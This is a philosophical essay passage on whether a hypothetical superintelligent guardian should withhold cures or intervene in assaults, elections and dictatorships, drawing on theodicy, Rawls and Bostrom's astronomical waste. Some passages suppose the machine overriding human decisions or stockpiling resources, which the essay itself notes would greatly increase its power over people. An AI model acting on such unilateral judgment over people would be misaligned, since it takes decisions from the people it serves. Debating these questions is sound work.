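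People can also die because a discovery is delayed. Ischaemic heart disease, in which narrowed arteries starve the heart of blood, killed 9.5 million people in 2023, according to WHO's *The top 10 causes of death* (2026). If a machine withheld a cure so that researchers could find it themselves, and they took ten years, about 95 million people would die of the disease in that time at the 2023 rate. Many of them would have died of something else a few years later even with the cure, so they would lose only those few years of life.

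Publishing a cure might not be enough to save the people who need it. WHO's *Progress in reducing child deaths slows* (2026) estimates that 4.9 million children died before the age of five in 2024, and that cheap, proven treatments could have prevented most of these deaths. People already knew how to save these children but didn't get the treatments to them. A superintelligence that only gave advice, or left instructions and withdrew, would have the same problem unless it also helped people put its guidance into practice.

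### Which harms could a machine remove without reducing agency?

These costs count against restraint only if the machine could remove the harms without taking away the agency that restraint protects. Four cases show how much its ability to do this varies.

A superintelligence could offer a cure for malaria without taking any decision away from people, as long as they can refuse it. Nobody decides to catch malaria, and a cured patient can do more than a sick one. The same applies to diseases that people risk by choice. A cure for lung cancer, unlike a tobacco ban, would let smokers keep smoking. But unlike a pill, a plan to wipe out the mosquitoes that carry malaria would need a public decision, because individuals couldn't refuse it.

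When the machine stops an assault, it does override the attacker's choice to hit someone. But he is trying to control another person's body, and the assault would take far more agency from the victim than stopping it takes from the attacker. If the machine waits until he strikes, he can also change his mind before then.

A couple's unhappy marriage may result from hundreds of their own decisions, including the decision to marry. The machine couldn't guarantee them a happy life without making or steering those decisions. It could tell them what it foresees if both of them asked, although even that might in effect make the decision for them. If one of them later became violent, it could stop the violence without having prevented the marriage. With many harms, the machine can likewise remove one part but has to leave the rest to the people involved.

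If a machine chose the winner of an election, the voters would have nothing to decide, even if it chose well. But an election also binds people who voted against the result. The machine could protect them by stopping any winner from killing opponents or cancelling the next vote. It would still have to let voters adopt a foolish budget, and some people might be poorer for decades because of it.

A harm is therefore easiest to remove when nobody's decision causes it, and hardest when the harm is the decision itself. Most deaths are much closer to the first case. WHO's ten leading causes of death in 2023 were all diseases, and they accounted for 54% of all deaths. Most of the 63 million deaths that a guardian against extinction would allow therefore result from a limit that covers far more than people's decisions, and preserving agency doesn't require them.

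Ending most deaths would still affect people's choices indirectly. Ritchie and Mathieu give 132 million births for 2025, so without any deaths the population would have grown by that much instead of 69 million. Adding 132 million people every year would double the population in about 62 years. People might eventually have to limit births or settle other planets, and a limit on births would restrict a very personal decision. But possible crowding in sixty years is a weak reason to let people die now, especially when a superintelligence could help find more room.

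### The problem of evil

Some religious explanations of why God allows suffering resemble the arguments for a restrained machine.

The philosopher John Hick argued in *Evil and the God of Love* (1966) that God created people immature and gave them a world in which they could develop. Hick drew on Irenaeus, a second-century bishop. Hick thought that people in a world where nobody could be harmed would have no use for courage and no reason to care for one another. Like fun theory, this view supports leaving people with real challenges.

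The idea that suffering builds character doesn't explain why so many babies die. WHO estimates that 2.3 million newborns died in 2024, before they could have developed any character. Their parents may have become more compassionate, but then the children died for somebody else's improvement. The idea also doesn't explain why these losses are so unevenly distributed. Sub-Saharan Africa has 31% of the world's births but 58% of deaths before the age of five, according to the UN Statistics Division, and nobody thinks that parents elsewhere lack character because more of their children survive.

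Hick knew that suffering often crushes people instead of improving them. He suggested that suffering has to seem random, because people would feel little sympathy if everyone suffered only as much as they deserved or needed. He also believed that everyone's development continues after death and ends well, but the designers of a machine can't offer that to a child who dies.

In the 1970s, Alvin Plantinga developed the free-will defence, arguing that even God may have been unable to create free people who never do wrong. If freedom is valuable enough, God could be justified in creating people who sometimes misuse it. This might also give a superintelligence a reason to allow some murders and wars, which cause about 1% of deaths, but it gives little reason not to prevent malaria.

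Preserving free will doesn't clearly justify allowing murder either. In *The Problem of Pain* (1940), C. S. Lewis imagined God making a wooden beam go soft whenever someone used it as a weapon. He objected that wrong actions would then be impossible and people would no longer have free will. The Sysop would create almost exactly this world, yet people in it could still lie, break promises, abandon friends and vote selfishly, so they would keep many serious moral choices.

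Both views have more trouble with William Rowe's 1979 example of a fawn that is badly burned in a forest fire and suffers for several days before it dies, without anyone ever finding out. Its suffering improves nobody's character and results from nobody's free choice. Rowe concluded that some suffering probably serves no greater good. Even someone who accepts that people need some hardship can object that there is far more of it than they need.

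The comparison between God and a machine fails in an important way, because designers must choose the machine's policy in advance. A defender of God begins with the world as it is and can say that God may have reasons beyond human understanding. Designers can't justify a policy by reasons they don't know. They have to name the benefit they expect from letting a harm continue and decide whether it justifies the harm.

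Unlike theologians, designers could also ask people which hardships they want to keep, try a policy in one region, and change it if the results were bad. They may have a reason for restraint that an all-knowing God would not, since they might have made a mistake in building the machine. That possibility would justify a cautious trial, but this reason would weaken with experience, as the machine's uncertainty about itself does.

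### Who pays for restraint

Healthy adults in well-governed countries would get most of the benefits of restraint, since they already have many choices to protect. Other people would bear more of the harm.

If a superintelligence treated only people who asked for themselves, all 4.9 million deaths before the age of five would still occur each year, because young children can't ask for a cure. If parents could ask for them and between 1% and 10% declined, between 49,000 and 490,000 young children would still die each year. Courts in several countries already order blood transfusions for children whose parents refuse them on religious grounds. A superintelligence could follow the same principle and treat any child in mortal danger, leaving them to make their own treatment decisions as adults.

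A machine that stayed out of politics would not protect people from abusive rulers, because it would treat a dictator's decisions as his country's. Attackers killed at least 5,307 human rights defenders, journalists and trade unionists between 2015 and 2024, according to the United Nations. Curing everyone, including dictators, might make matters worse, because a dictator's death sometimes allows a country to change. Stalin and Mao both died in office, and with a cure for ageing they might have ruled for centuries.

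Withholding a cure from a whole population to get rid of its ruler would be cruel. The superintelligence would do better to protect people's right to leave and to stop rulers from using violence against them. But rulers also control people by locking them up. About 3.6 million people were in prison without a sentence in 2024, according to the UN Statistics Division. Some were dangerous suspects awaiting trial and others had probably done nothing wrong, so the superintelligence would have to judge which governments were entitled to hold them.

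**Animals.** People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals for food each year. A machine that protected only human agency would leave farmers free to continue, and the animals would have no say in that policy. It could offer meat grown without animals, which would spare many of them while barely limiting anyone's freedom. In the wild, it could rescue a fawn from a forest fire, as in William Rowe's example, without overriding any human decision. But ending predation everywhere would transform landscapes that people care about and might want to leave alone.

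With 132 million births a year, most people alive after several decades would have had no say in the superintelligence's original policy. Some people alive at the start would also have voted against it. If the superintelligence acted only to prevent extinction, a dying patient could reasonably complain that she was losing her life because other people wanted independence.

The philosopher John Rawls proposed judging social arrangements by what people would choose if they didn't know their own place in them. Someone who might turn out to be sick, or a newborn in a poor country, would be unlikely to choose a guardian that withheld cures. They might well choose one that offered cures but did not interfere in elections. Letting people opt out of the guardian's restraint in matters that mainly affect themselves would also shift much of the burden to those who want that restraint.

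### The cost of delay

Restraint could also affect people who don't yet exist, by delaying the settlement of other stars. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, calculated how many lives would never begin because of such a delay. He used the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes ours and has about 10^13 stars. With advanced technology, each star might power computers performing 10^42 operations a second. A human brain performs perhaps 10^17, so the supercluster could support 10^38 simulated minds at once. If each lived for a century, every century of delay would prevent 10^38 lives, or about 10^29 a second.

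His more cautious estimate leaves out simulated minds and assumes that each star could support ten billion biological people. A one-second delay would still mean the loss of more than 10^13 lives.

Despite these numbers, Bostrom concluded that utilitarians who want as much well-being as possible should care far more about whether people eventually settle the galaxies than about how quickly they do it. Galaxies last for billions of years, and he calculated that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. A thousand-year pause would therefore be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by one ten-thousandth of a percentage point. Such a utilitarian could accept a machine that waited for human permission, even through a long period in which people learned to govern themselves, provided that the wait made a permanent disaster slightly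 less likely.

On this view, a permanent limit is much worse than a delay. If a gatekeeper kept people in the Solar System forever, they would lose nearly everything Bostrom counted. According to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, writers who use that phrase often mean this kind of loss, although Bostrom wrote about delay.

Others reply that nobody is harmed by never existing. Bostrom considered a view of this kind, on which we have obligations mainly to people who exist now or will exist whatever we do. On that view, speed matters much more, because people alive today need better medicine soon to see any of this future. About 0.8% of the present population would die with each year of delay. Everyone alive at the start of a thousand-year pause would die before it ended unless the machine offered them a cure for ageing in the meantime.

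One attractive combination of designs would have a machine offer cures at once, to protect people alive now, but leave the settlement of other galaxies until people had decided what they wanted to do there. To reduce waste in the meantime, the machine could gather and store resources without choosing how to use them. But that would greatly increase its power over the people still deciding, and some of them might prefer to leave the stars alone.
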